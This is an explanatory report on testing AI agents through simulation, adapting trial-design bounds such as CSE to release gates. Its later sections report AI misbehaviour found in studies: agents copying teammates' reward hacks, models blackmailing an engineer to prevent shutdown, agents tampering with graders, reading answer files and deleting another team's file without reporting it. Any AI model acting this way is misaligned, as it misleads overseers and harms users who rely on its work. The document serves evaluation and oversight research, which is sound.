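Test scenarios for a general-purpose AI agent can differ in many ways, including what the user wants, what the files contain, which tools and permissions the agent has, how long it works and who else is involved. Most of these are text or software rather than numbers, so they have no obvious scale along which to space a grid. Developers have four main ways to choose scenarios instead.

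A taxonomy of uses is the closest equivalent to the EU's list. The developer divides use into categories and tests each one. If six features of a task can each take ten values, there are a million combinations, and testing each once at $5 per run would cost $5 million. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values, which would take a little over 100 tests here but could miss a failure that occurs only when three features take particular values. Like the driving tags, a taxonomy also leaves out whatever its creators didn't think of. Developers could borrow de Gelder's second measure and report what share of real use fits none of their categories.

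Sampling from real usage avoids much of this, because users supply the scenarios in realistic proportions. OpenAI did this when it tested new models on past ChatGPT conversations. But a sample can still miss rare uses. OpenAI's analysis covered 1.3 million conversations, and a sample of that size has a 27% chance of containing no example of a use that makes up one conversation in a million. Past conversations also reflect what earlier models could do. Once a new model can manage a company's accounts, people will ask it to, but the old logs will contain few such requests.

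In an automated search for failures, another AI model typically writes test scenarios, checks how the target behaves and produces variations on the most promising ones. This can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach, but it doesn't measure how common they are unless the developer can work out how much the search over-represents them. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the target may be safe or the searcher may be weak. In AuditBench, even the best tool often missed the planted behaviour. Search works better for driving, where the distance between two vehicles shows how close a test came to a crash.

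In expert red-teaming, people with relevant knowledge, such as security specialists, try to make the system fail. They can introduce dangers that have no precedent in the logs, but they have time for relatively few attempts, and another team might find different problems. In FDA's example, the doctors can exclude death rates below 75% because they have extensive experience of the disease. No comparable records exist for red-teamers, so they can add scenarios to a list but can't rule out the rest.

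These methods make up for some of one another's weaknesses, and the EU's requirement to use both data and expert analysis is a sensible model for AI. But the scenarios can still miss a dimension if no tester thinks to vary it and past usage doesn't include it.

### Other agents as a missing dimension

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test what difference this makes. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions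 forbade.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

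Suppose a developer considers a cheating rate above 10% unsafe, tests GPT-5.6 Luna working alone in 100 runs, and clears it if it cheats in 10 or fewer. The model will pass 91% of the time. Clearing it is the right decision for solo work, and more solo runs would confirm that decision without revealing the 94%.

Rejecting the cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer checking the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. If a tester had chosen only the second problem and treated the agents as independent,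 which agents in one network are not, the rule of three would have put the cheating rate below 0.1%.

The experiments also show why it is hard to judge whether AI scenarios are spaced closely enough. In a drug trial, a small change in the death rate changes the simulated data only slightly, so neighbouring scenarios have similar error rates. In the experiments, agents in teams cheated more than solo agents even while the shared record was empty. Vaid traced this to one line in the team's instructions, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. With an empty record, 4 of 68 team agents cheated without that line, while 30 of 68 solo agents cheated with it. Adding one line would be a very small change on almost any grid, but the failure rates here were 6% and 44%.

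This is strong evidence that solo tests can miss a large risk, but weaker evidence about how large the risk is in practice. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The ranking of models may also differ elsewhere. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

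Before teams of agents became common, expert judgement was probably the most likely of the four methods to suggest this test. Vaid's prediction came from research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. A taxonomy based on what users ask for would have no category for what a teammate did in the previous round, and logs of one-to-one conversations would contain no examples of it.

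Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. A developer could instead make a narrower claim, much as the EU began with parking. For example, the safety case for a bank's customer service agent could state as operating conditions that the agent has four tools, a known set of customers and no access to other agents' work. If the bank later connected its agents through a shared record, it would be in the same position as the sponsor whose placebo death rate turned out to be 50%. Its earlier tests would no longer cover the actual conditions, and it would need new tests before relying on the safety case again.

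## From a grid of scenarios to a guarantee over a region

FDA relies on judgement for the gaps between the scenarios in a grid. Continuous Simulation Extension (CSE), which Yang and colleagues used to map the basket trial and the four-arm design, replaces that judgement with a proof. Neighbouring scenarios produce almost the same data, so a decision rule that depends only on the data must have similar error rates in both, and statisticians can calculate the largest possible difference.

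### The bound

Suppose a statistician has simulated scenario $\theta_0$ and wants to know the error rate in a neighbouring scenario $\theta$. Let $X$ be all the data from one trial, and let $F(X)$ be 1 if those data lead to a wrong conclusion and 0 if they don't. The error rate $f$ is the average of $F$. As in importance sampling, the average in one scenario equals a reweighted average in the other:

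$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[F(X)\,r(X)\big], \qquad r(X) = \frac{p_\theta(X)}{p_{\theta_0}(X)}.$$

The weight $r(X)$ is how many times likelier the data are in the new scenario than in the simulated one. The statistician could estimate this average directly, but would have to do so for each of infinitely many neighbours. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives an upper limit instead. For any $q > 1$,

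$$\mathbb{E}[F r] \le \big(\mathbb{E}[F^p]\big)^{1/p}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r^q]\big)^{1/q}, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{p} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{q}.$$

Since $F$ is always 0 or 1, $F^p$ equals $F$, and its average is the error rate $a$ in the simulated scenario. Therefore

$$f(\theta) \le a^{\,1-1/q}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[r(X)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The first factor is the simulated error rate, made somewhat larger by an exponent below 1. The increase allows for the possibility that the trial's mistakes happen on exactly the data that become more likely in the new scenario. The second factor measures how much the data differ between the two scenarios, and equals 1 if they don't differ. The decision rule affects the formula only through $a$, so the formula is the same for a trial with one look and a trial with nine.

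The inequality holds for every $q$, so the statistician can use the $q$ that gives the lowest limit. A large $q$ keeps the first factor close to $a$ but inflates the second, because it gives more weight to rare data with a very high ratio.

The simplest example is a single standardised result that follows a normal curve with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The treatment is useless at $\theta = 0$ and harmful below it, and the trial concludes benefit if the result exceeds 1.96. For a step of size $v$ from the simulated scenario, the second factor works out to a simple expression, and the bound becomes

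$$f(\theta_0 + v) \le a^{\,1-1/q}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(q-1)\,v^2}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the statistician knows that the error rate at $\theta_0 = -0.25$, for a slightly harmful treatment, is 1.36%, and wants to bound the error rate at zero, a step of $v = 0.25$ away. The bound is 12% with $q = 2$ and 6.8% with $q = 50$. It is smallest when $q = \sqrt{2\ln(1/a)}/v$, which is about 11.7 here. The first factor is then 1.96% and the second is 1.40, which gives a bound of 2.73%. The true error rate at zero is 2.5%.

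Older inequalities give much looser bounds over the same step. Pinsker's inequality gives 13.9%. *A Rigorous Framework for Trial Design via Simulation* (Sklar, 2021) presents an earlier version of the method that uses the slope of the error rate as well as its value. That version gives 5.3% even if the statistician knows the slope exactly. A looser bound requires the simulated scenarios to be closer together, and Sklar's example with two unknowns took about 10 billion simulated trials.

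In a trial the size of SHINE, a step of 0.25 corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 percentage points between the arms. Larger trials need finer grids, because more patients make the same difference in success rates easier to detect. A trial with four times as many patients needs steps half as long in every direction.

### Validation and calibration

Yang and colleagues turn the bound into two procedures. Both start by dividing the region of interest into small tiles and simulating one scenario in each.

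Validation checks a design that is already fixed. The statistician simulates the trial at the chosen point in each tile, counts the wrong conclusions, and takes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound to allow for Monte Carlo error. The formula then extends that bound to the rest of the tile. For the families of data that Yang and colleagues consider, the extended bound is always highest at a corner, so a computer needs to check only the corners. With 100,000 repetitions in the normal example, the upper bound at −0.25 would typically be about 1.42% instead of 1.36%, and the bound at zero would rise from 2.73% to about 2.85%.

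The confidence level, say 95%, applies to each scenario separately, but it also limits the chance of passing a bad design to 5% across the whole region. A design passes only if every bound is below the limit. If the true error rate exceeds the limit anywhere, the design has to pass at that point too, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. This holds even for a region with millions of tiles, where many of the bounds will be too low by chance. Adding tiles doesn't make a bad design more likely to pass, though it can make a sound one fail.

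To calibrate the decision threshold, the statistician solves the formula for the highest error rate at the simulated point that keeps the error rate below 2.5% across the whole tile. In the normal example, this is 1.23%. With 1,000 simulated trials at that point, the statistician ranks the results from most to least favourable to the treatment and sets the threshold at the 12th, because 12/1,001 is just under 1.23%. The design uses the strictest threshold that any tile requires.

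With only 100 simulated trials, the threshold would have to be the single most favourable result, which gives an error rate of about 1%. With 50, no threshold would qualify, so the trial could never lead to approval. Running too few simulations therefore reduces the trial's power without reducing patient protection, which gives the sponsor a reason to run more. In ordinary grid simulation, by contrast, a sponsor who runs fewer repetitions may get a falsely low estimate of the error rate.

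The calibrated guarantee holds on average over the random numbers used in the simulations, so any one run might produce a threshold whose true error rate is slightly above or below 2.5%. This variation shrinks as the number of simulations grows.

### Four arms in five days

The four-arm design has up to 800 patients and five analyses, and the unknowns are the four success rates. Yang and colleagues calibrated only the threshold for the final analysis, because changing the earlier thresholds can have odd effects in a trial with several treatments. A stricter early threshold that blocks one treatment may lead the trial to approve a different useless one later.

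The region covers success rates from about 27% to 73% in every arm. (The paper's introduction gives the upper end as 76%, but the case study uses log-odds from −1 to 1, which correspond to 27% and 73%.) The calculation used 38.6 million tiles and 960 billion simulated trials, and took five days on one graphics processor. For the basket trial, which has no interim decisions, 7.3 trillion simulated trials took four hours.

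Most of the computation went to the parts of the region where the error rate was high. Pilot simulations showed which parts needed small tiles, and the number of repetitions per tile ranged from 2,048 to 524,288. According to the paper, a uniformly fine grid would have needed 160 million times as much computation. The tile sizes it reports imply a factor closer to 1,000, but even then the five-day run would have taken more than ten years.

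The calibrated design requires a 93.7% probability that the treatment is better than the control. Yang and colleagues estimate that its true error rate at the worst point is about 2.3%. This is about 0.2 points below the limit, with 0.16 points due to Monte Carlo error and only 0.06 due to extending the results across tiles. The proof itself therefore reduces power only slightly, at least for a design with four unknowns.

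### Where the guarantee stops

The case study used the equivalent of about 79 tiles along each of four dimensions, one for each unknown. At the same density, covering five unknowns would take the same processor more than a year, and covering six would take about 85 years. Yang and colleagues report a practical limit of roughly four unknowns, though better methods and more processors would help.

The guarantee also ends at the edge of the region, and for this design the error rate rises to about 3.1% beyond it. A technique from Berger and Boos (1994) partly solves this problem. The analyst uses the trial's data to calculate a range that contains the true values of the unknowns with, say, 99.9% confidence, then controls the error rate at 2.4% within that range. Adding the 0.1% chance that the range misses the true values gives a total error rate of at most 2.5%.

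The most serious condition is that the data must follow a known family of probability models. The case study assumes that each patient in an arm succeeds independently with the same probability. If later patients are healthier than earlier ones, the real trial is outside the region, however wide the region is. Adaptive rules don't break the guarantee, because the statistician can imagine that every possible patient's outcome exists in advance and that the trial reveals some of them. Mistakes in the trial's analysis code don't break it either, provided the real trial runs the same code, because the simulation measures the error rate of the rule as programmed.

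There is no sign that a regulator has relied on CSE for a decision or published a criticism of it. The team describes its contact with regulators in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a 2025 report on projects the blog had funded. They showed the software to groups at the FDA and the EMA, who encouraged them to start by using it as a supplementary analysis in submissions. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety research.

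The regulators' advice seems reasonable. CSE settles whether a grid is fine enough, but regulators and sponsors also argue about whether the range and the model are right. Sklar listed both questions as open challenges in 2021, and ordinary practice has not changed much since. *StatClaim* (2026) describes new trial-design software that checks simulated Type I error only at the scenarios the user supplies, and states that the assessment applies only to those points.

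*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) uses related ideas to calculate how reliable a machine is from tests of its parts. It divides the unknowns into cells and reserves part of the permitted error for the simulation. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) uses no grid. It estimates the nuisance parameters from the experiment's data, shifts the estimates in an optimistic direction, and simulates from the result. This method handles many more designs, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the experiment grows, whereas CSE's holds for a trial of any size.

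### Using the bound on AI tests

CSE could apply almost unchanged to an AI release gate. Suppose a gate draws its tests from four categories of use, each with an unknown failure rate. If the tests are independent, the data are four sets of successes and failures, as in the four-arm trial. A developer could calibrate the gate so that the probability of false clearance stays below 5% for every combination of failure rates in the region that counts as unsafe. This calibration would have exposed the flaw in the gate that pooled ten areas of use and missed a system failing in only one of them, although CSE cannot currently handle ten unknowns. If the grader's miss rate is also unknown, it adds another.

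Hölder's inequality is useful in a second way, because it can compare two mixes of requests as well as two success rates. As $q$ grows without limit, the bound becomes

$$\text{failure rate in use} \le \text{failure rate in testing} \times \max_x \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in testing}}.$$

In the earlier example, password resets made up a tenth of the test requests and a quarter of real ones, so the largest ratio is 2.5. The system failed 0.4% of the time in testing, so it can fail at most 1% of the time in use, which is the true rate. The developer doesn't need to know that password resets are the problem. But the test requests within each category have to resemble the real ones. If users send a kind of request that the tests never included, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

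The inequality can't do the same for changes to the AI system or its instructions. It needs a description of how the data shift as the scenario changes. The data shift gradually as a success rate changes, but in Vaid's experiments, one added line of instructions changed the cheating rate from 6% to 44%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which replacing one Claude model with a smaller one in a program that tests hypotheses raised the program's estimated Type I error rate from 8.2% to 78%.

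### Making the system's behaviour smooth

One way around this is to add randomness to the system itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did so for programs that classify images, which an attacker can often fool by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Their system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the winner gets a share $p$ of the votes in the long run, no change to the image smaller than

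$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard normal curve with probability $p$ below it.

Randomized smoothing is mathematically close to CSE. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes smoothing in general as a limit on how much a yes-or-no outcome can change when its input distribution moves a given distance. Cohen and colleagues find the worst possible classifier directly, using an argument from the theory of hypothesis tests, and prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about the classifier. The same argument applied to the normal example gives exactly 2.5% instead of 2.73%, because the ordinary test is the worst case. CSE's bound is slightly looser but easy to calculate for other kinds of data and across whole tiles.

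On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images under any change within a radius of 0.5, and for 12% within a radius of 3. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255, in a picture with about 50,000 pixels. The method works for networks of any size, which was a real advance. But each guarantee covers only tiny changes to one image, and the approach relies on images that are close together having similar content. This often fails for text, since adding the word "not" to a request is a small edit by most measures but can reverse what the user wants.

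### Certificates for language models

For language models, researchers now mostly certify an average over a distribution of inputs instead of trying to cover every input in a region. The developer defines the distribution, draws independent prompts from it, counts the failures and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such distributions. For instance, a programmer can link related harmful questions in a network, and each random path through the network becomes a conversation. In one test, the small model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance, with 95% confidence, of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

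For a single prompt, researchers can sometimes do better than sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the possible answers form a tree. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the branches most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm, as judged by the chosen classifier. This can prove that a model is dangerous, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which the paper gets by sampling. *BEAVER* (2025) combines exact bounds for each prompt with a statistical guarantee based on the 300 prompts sampled for each task. For each of five models, it reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky.

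These certificates are reliable while the distribution stays the same. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a method that lets a model abstain when it is unsure, so that errors stay below a chosen limit. Between 1 of 409 and 1 of 261 certified set-ups broke the limit on new data, depending on the version of the method. The method also certified nothing, even at a limit of 20%, on a set of factual questions that the model got wrong 80% of the time.

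The results are much worse when the questions change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) set confidence thresholds using school science questions and a 20% error limit, then reused them on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. One model's error rate exceeded the limit by 30.6 percentage points. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so this change was small compared with those a general-purpose assistant encounters.

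Long conversations also weaken the guarantee. If each turn has at least a 99% probability of being safe, multiplying the probabilities gives a guarantee of only 61% that all 50 turns in a conversation are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains better figures by sorting conversations into types and modelling how the margin of safety changes from turn to turn, but this adds assumptions about how conversations develop.

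### AI systems that run statistical tests

The closest AI counterpart to FDA's practice is a system from Sun and colleagues, in which AI analysts plan and run a statistical analysis, for example to decide whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream like the original. Another model keeps proposing improvements. Before each new version is deployed, a validator runs it on fresh simulated studies in which the correct answer is "no", and accepts it only if the upper bound on its Type I error rate is below 4.52% in every scenario. The required confidence rises with each update, so that the chance of ever deploying a version whose error rate is above 4.52% stays below 0.5%.

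In the generic drug example, versions deployed without checks had error rates as high as 9.8%, while those that passed the validator stayed at or below 4.5%. The proof covers only the simulated scenarios. On 690 others, the deployed versions stayed within the 5% target in at least 666, and the rest reached at most 5.8%. In all the exceptions, patients dropped out for reasons related to their results. CSE's bound could extend the guarantee to some scenarios the proof doesn't cover, because it holds for any rule that depends only on the data, even a language model's erratic one. But the bound requires a known family of probability models, and many of these scenarios reuse data from real studies instead.

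Sun and colleagues also found a bound on the analyst's error rate that holds whichever language model is used. If the analyst can only choose among a fixed set of analyses, its error rate can't exceed that of a rule that returns "yes" whenever any of them does. The validator can test that rule without running the language model. This works because the system has few possible actions, which is a reason to restrict what an AI agent can do wherever a guarantee matters.

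### Why open-ended use is not covered

| Method | What it guarantees | Over which inputs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE, by Yang and colleagues | A rule's error rate stays below a limit | Every scenario in a bounded region | A known family of probability models, about four unknowns |
| Smoothing, by Cohen and colleagues | The answer doesn't change | Every image within a set distance of one image | The system votes over noisy copies |
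| Prompt sampling, by Chaudhary and colleagues | The average failure rate lies in an interval | A distribution that someone has written | Independent draws, a reliable grader |
| Tree search, by Nazeri and colleagues | The probability of harm is at least some value | One prompt | A fixed model, a reliable harm classifier |
| Continual validation, by Sun and colleagues | False positives stay below a limit through repeated updates | The simulated scenarios | Real data match a scenario, and the system can't tell simulated studies from real ones |

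Every method in the table needs someone to define the inputs first. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose assistant, because its uses keep changing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states that its certificate holds only while the model, its settings, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay fixed, and that a change in any of them requires a new calculation.

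Attackers are a particular difficulty because they can change how often each attack occurs. A certificate can cover known attacks if the developer includes them in the distribution. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies how often a filter misses malicious requests, assuming that the test attacks are independent draws from the attacks the filter will receive. But an attacker who finds an attack that works will reuse and share it. Even if the filter misses only one attack in 1,000, that attack could soon make up most of those it receives.

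For narrower systems, a developer could turn the bound on changes in the mix of requests into an operating condition. Suppose tests show with high confidence that a bank's customer service agent fails on less than 0.1% of requests, and the safety case allows 1%. The guarantee then holds as long as no category of request becomes more than ten times as common as it was in testing and the requests within each category stay similar. The bank can check the first condition from its logs. The guarantee would no longer hold if the agent received even one request from a category that the tests left out.

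## How simulation results get gamed

Most of the methods described so far guard against bad luck and against gaps between scenarios. They assume that the person running the simulation wants an accurate result, but a sponsor or developer usually wants a favorable one. They can make a result look better than the truth without inventing any numbers, and perhaps without meaning to. An AI system can also distort a result by exploiting flaws in its test.

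### Making a useless method look good

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a plausible-sounding statistical method that they expected to offer no advantage on the data they planned to simulate, and then made it look superior. The method, AINET, predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. It modifies the elastic net, a standard technique that limits the weight a prediction formula gives each variable, by adding importance scores from another standard technique, the random forest.

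A protocol registered in advance fixed the competing methods, the measure of accuracy and 128 scenarios. Under it, AINET performed almost identically to the ordinary elastic net and no better than logistic regression, the simplest competitor.

The researchers then cheated in three steps. First, they added scenarios in which only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear, and AINET beat logistic regression in some of these. Second, they dropped the elastic net from the comparison because AINET still barely improved on it. Third, they reported only the scenarios with few cases of disease per variable, where AINET looked best. Every figure in the final comparison came from a real simulation, and each step had a plausible excuse, for example that journals want concise reports, or that AINET suits data with many variables and few patients.

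Pawel and colleagues list other practices that are harder to notice. A researcher can tune the favoured method carefully and leave its rivals at their default settings. A researcher can also wait until the results are in to choose the measure of success, or to decide how to treat repetitions in which a method gives no answer. AI developers also have to decide how to treat missing results, because agent runs sometimes crash or time out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs crash and 2 of the other 900 fail. The failure rate is 0.2% if the developer leaves out the crashes, and 10.2% if they count as failures. Either rule might be defensible, but a developer who sees both figures before choosing will be tempted to pick the rule that gives the lower one.

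Warning signs include a comparison that omits an obvious competitor and a new method that is never outperformed. Pawel and colleagues want reviewers to ask for conditions in which the method is expected to do badly. For a release gate, these would include systems designed to pass when they should not, such as one that fails in a single area of use.

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing the results, so that readers can check the report against it. It works well for drug trials partly because a sponsor can't rehearse a trial on patients. But a statistician can run a simulation study overnight, keep the version that worked and register the protocol the next morning. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and say that nobody knows how well preregistration works for simulations. They still recommend it, along with blinding, in which the analyst keeps the methods'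 names shuffled until the analysis is final, or one team generates the data and another analyses them.

FDA's practice of asking for more scenarios probably protects against gaming better than preregistration does, because a sponsor can't easily prepare for scenarios the agency hasn't chosen yet.

### Trying again until the number is right

Suppose a design has a true Type I error rate of 2.6%, just over the limit. In 10,000 repetitions, the sponsor should expect about 260 wrong conclusions, with a standard error of 16. About 28% of the time, the count will be 250 or lower, and the design will appear to meet the 2.5% limit. If the sponsor tries ten random seeds, the chance that at least one gives a passing result is

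$$1 - (1 - 0.28)^{10} \approx 0.96.$$

The sponsor can then report that seed and leave out the other nine. The table shows how often a design with a true error rate of 2.6% appears to meet the limit.

| What the sponsor reports | 10,000 repetitions per seed | 100,000 repetitions per seed |
|---|---|---|
| The only seed tried | 28% | 2.4% |
| The best of ten seeds | 96% | 21% |
| The average of all ten seeds | 2.4% | almost never |

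Running more repetitions reduces the benefit of choosing a favorable seed, though it doesn't stop a sponsor from doing so. The lowest estimate from ten seeds is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true value, which is 0.24 percentage points with 10,000 repetitions and 0.08 with 100,000. At the 100,000 repetitions FDA suggests, choosing the seed is therefore a fairly minor problem, much less serious than choosing the scenarios.

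Fixing the seed in the protocol helps only if the sponsor hasn't already tried several. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the seed, or for both sides to agree to use a future lottery draw. The sponsor should also make one fresh run after settling the design, and report that result whatever it is.

The fresh run needs a new seed. Pawel and colleagues point out that a simulation enlarged with the same seed first reproduces the old data and then adds to them. In the example, a sponsor who extends a passing run from 10,000 to 100,000 repetitions with the old seed has about a 5% chance of passing again, compared with 2.4% for a fresh run. Adding repetitions until the estimate falls below the limit also biases the result, for the same reason that repeated looks at the data do in a trial.

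An estimate just under the limit, with no Monte Carlo error reported, should make a reader suspicious. An unusual number of repetitions should too.

AI developers can get the same effect by testing several versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before its Llama 4 release.

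To measure the benefit of submitting a model more than once, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. This gap is unsurprising because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a company could have published the higher score and hidden the lower one. With a margin that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Real versions differ in quality, so the highest scorer also tends to be a better model, and a reader who sees only its score can't tell how much of it is luck.

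Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. This probably matters little, because the test with identical copies is so simple. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score, forbid companies from withdrawing results, and limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time. A safety case should likewise state how many checkpoints the developer tested and give all the results.

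### Tuning to the test

Statisticians routinely tune designs, and the calibration of the Goldilocks threshold for SHINE was a legitimate example. Tuning becomes a problem when they use the same scenarios to tune a design and to evaluate it. Yang and colleagues warn that optimising a design in this way could move its errors to places nobody is checking. A statistician who keeps every change that lowers the error rate at six grid points has no reason to notice if it rises between them. The basket trial shows how much higher the error rate can be away from the scenario used for tuning.

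A direct remedy is for the reviewer to draw new scenarios from the agreed range after the sponsor freezes the design. If 30 randomly drawn scenarios all have error rates below the limit, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than 10% of the range is above it. This assumes enough repetitions to estimate each scenario's error rate precisely. Random draws can easily miss a narrow peak in the error rate, so they can't replace a search for the worst case. If the sponsor revises the design to fix failures in these scenarios, the reviewer has to draw new ones, because the design has now been tuned to the old ones.

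For an AI model, the equivalent mistake is training on the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix its Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of such answers.

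Training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The original model would almost never pass a release gate of 100 such dilemmas that allowed 5 failures, but the best retrained model would pass more than 99.9% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder for them to detect without reducing it much in general. They saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

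The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations they wrote, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This training matched the best result on the three tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The improvement is more convincing because the training looked so different from the tests. However, the team compared many sets of training data on the same three tests, so the best set's score may be partly luck, which makes the broader audit important evidence.

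Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a controlled experiment with Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar questions, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

A gap between a model's score on a familiar test and its score on a new test of the same quality is a sign that the model was trained on the familiar one. The new test has to differ in form as well as wording. New blackmail stories with different names would probably not have revealed the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping tests private helps, but developers can still train on imitations of a test they know only by description.

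### When the system exploits the test

A simulated patient can't look for a loophole in the trial, but an AI agent can look for one in its test. If the grader only checks that a program passes certain tests, the agent might rewrite the tests. This is one form of reward hacking, and it can happen even if the developer is completely honest. (A system may also behave better because it recognises a test, which is a separate problem.)

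In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

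OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The largest of these differences are too big to be chance, but the smaller ones are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios has the same weakness as the gate that pooled ten areas of use, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A developer whose system will do work resembling that scenario needs the figure for each scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and, as Faisal reports, pays for these public evaluations itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

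*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measures how much cheating changes test scores, which a cheating rate alone doesn't show. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files.

Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. The harshest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four of the models cheated more with an anti-cheating instruction than without one. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own software, which a developer might find harder to notice.

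Such cheating can make a system look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the safety case claims. If the case argues that a model is incapable of serious hacking, stolen answers make the model look more capable than it is, so the error is on the cautious side. If the case relies on the model doing its work properly, cheating hides failures. Whatever the score, cheating also counts against any argument that the developer can trust the model.

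Testers usually find cheating by reading the record of a run, which is too slow for people to do alone when there are many runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another AI model to review each agent's reasoning and actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it misses by running it on cheats that people had already found. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The US standards institute NIST also uses an automated reviewer and has people confirm each successful cheat it reports, but this check can't catch cheats the reviewer missed.

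Finding no cheating is weak evidence that none occurred unless the tester knows how much cheating the monitor misses. A correct final answer without the work that should have led to it is a more useful sign of cheating.

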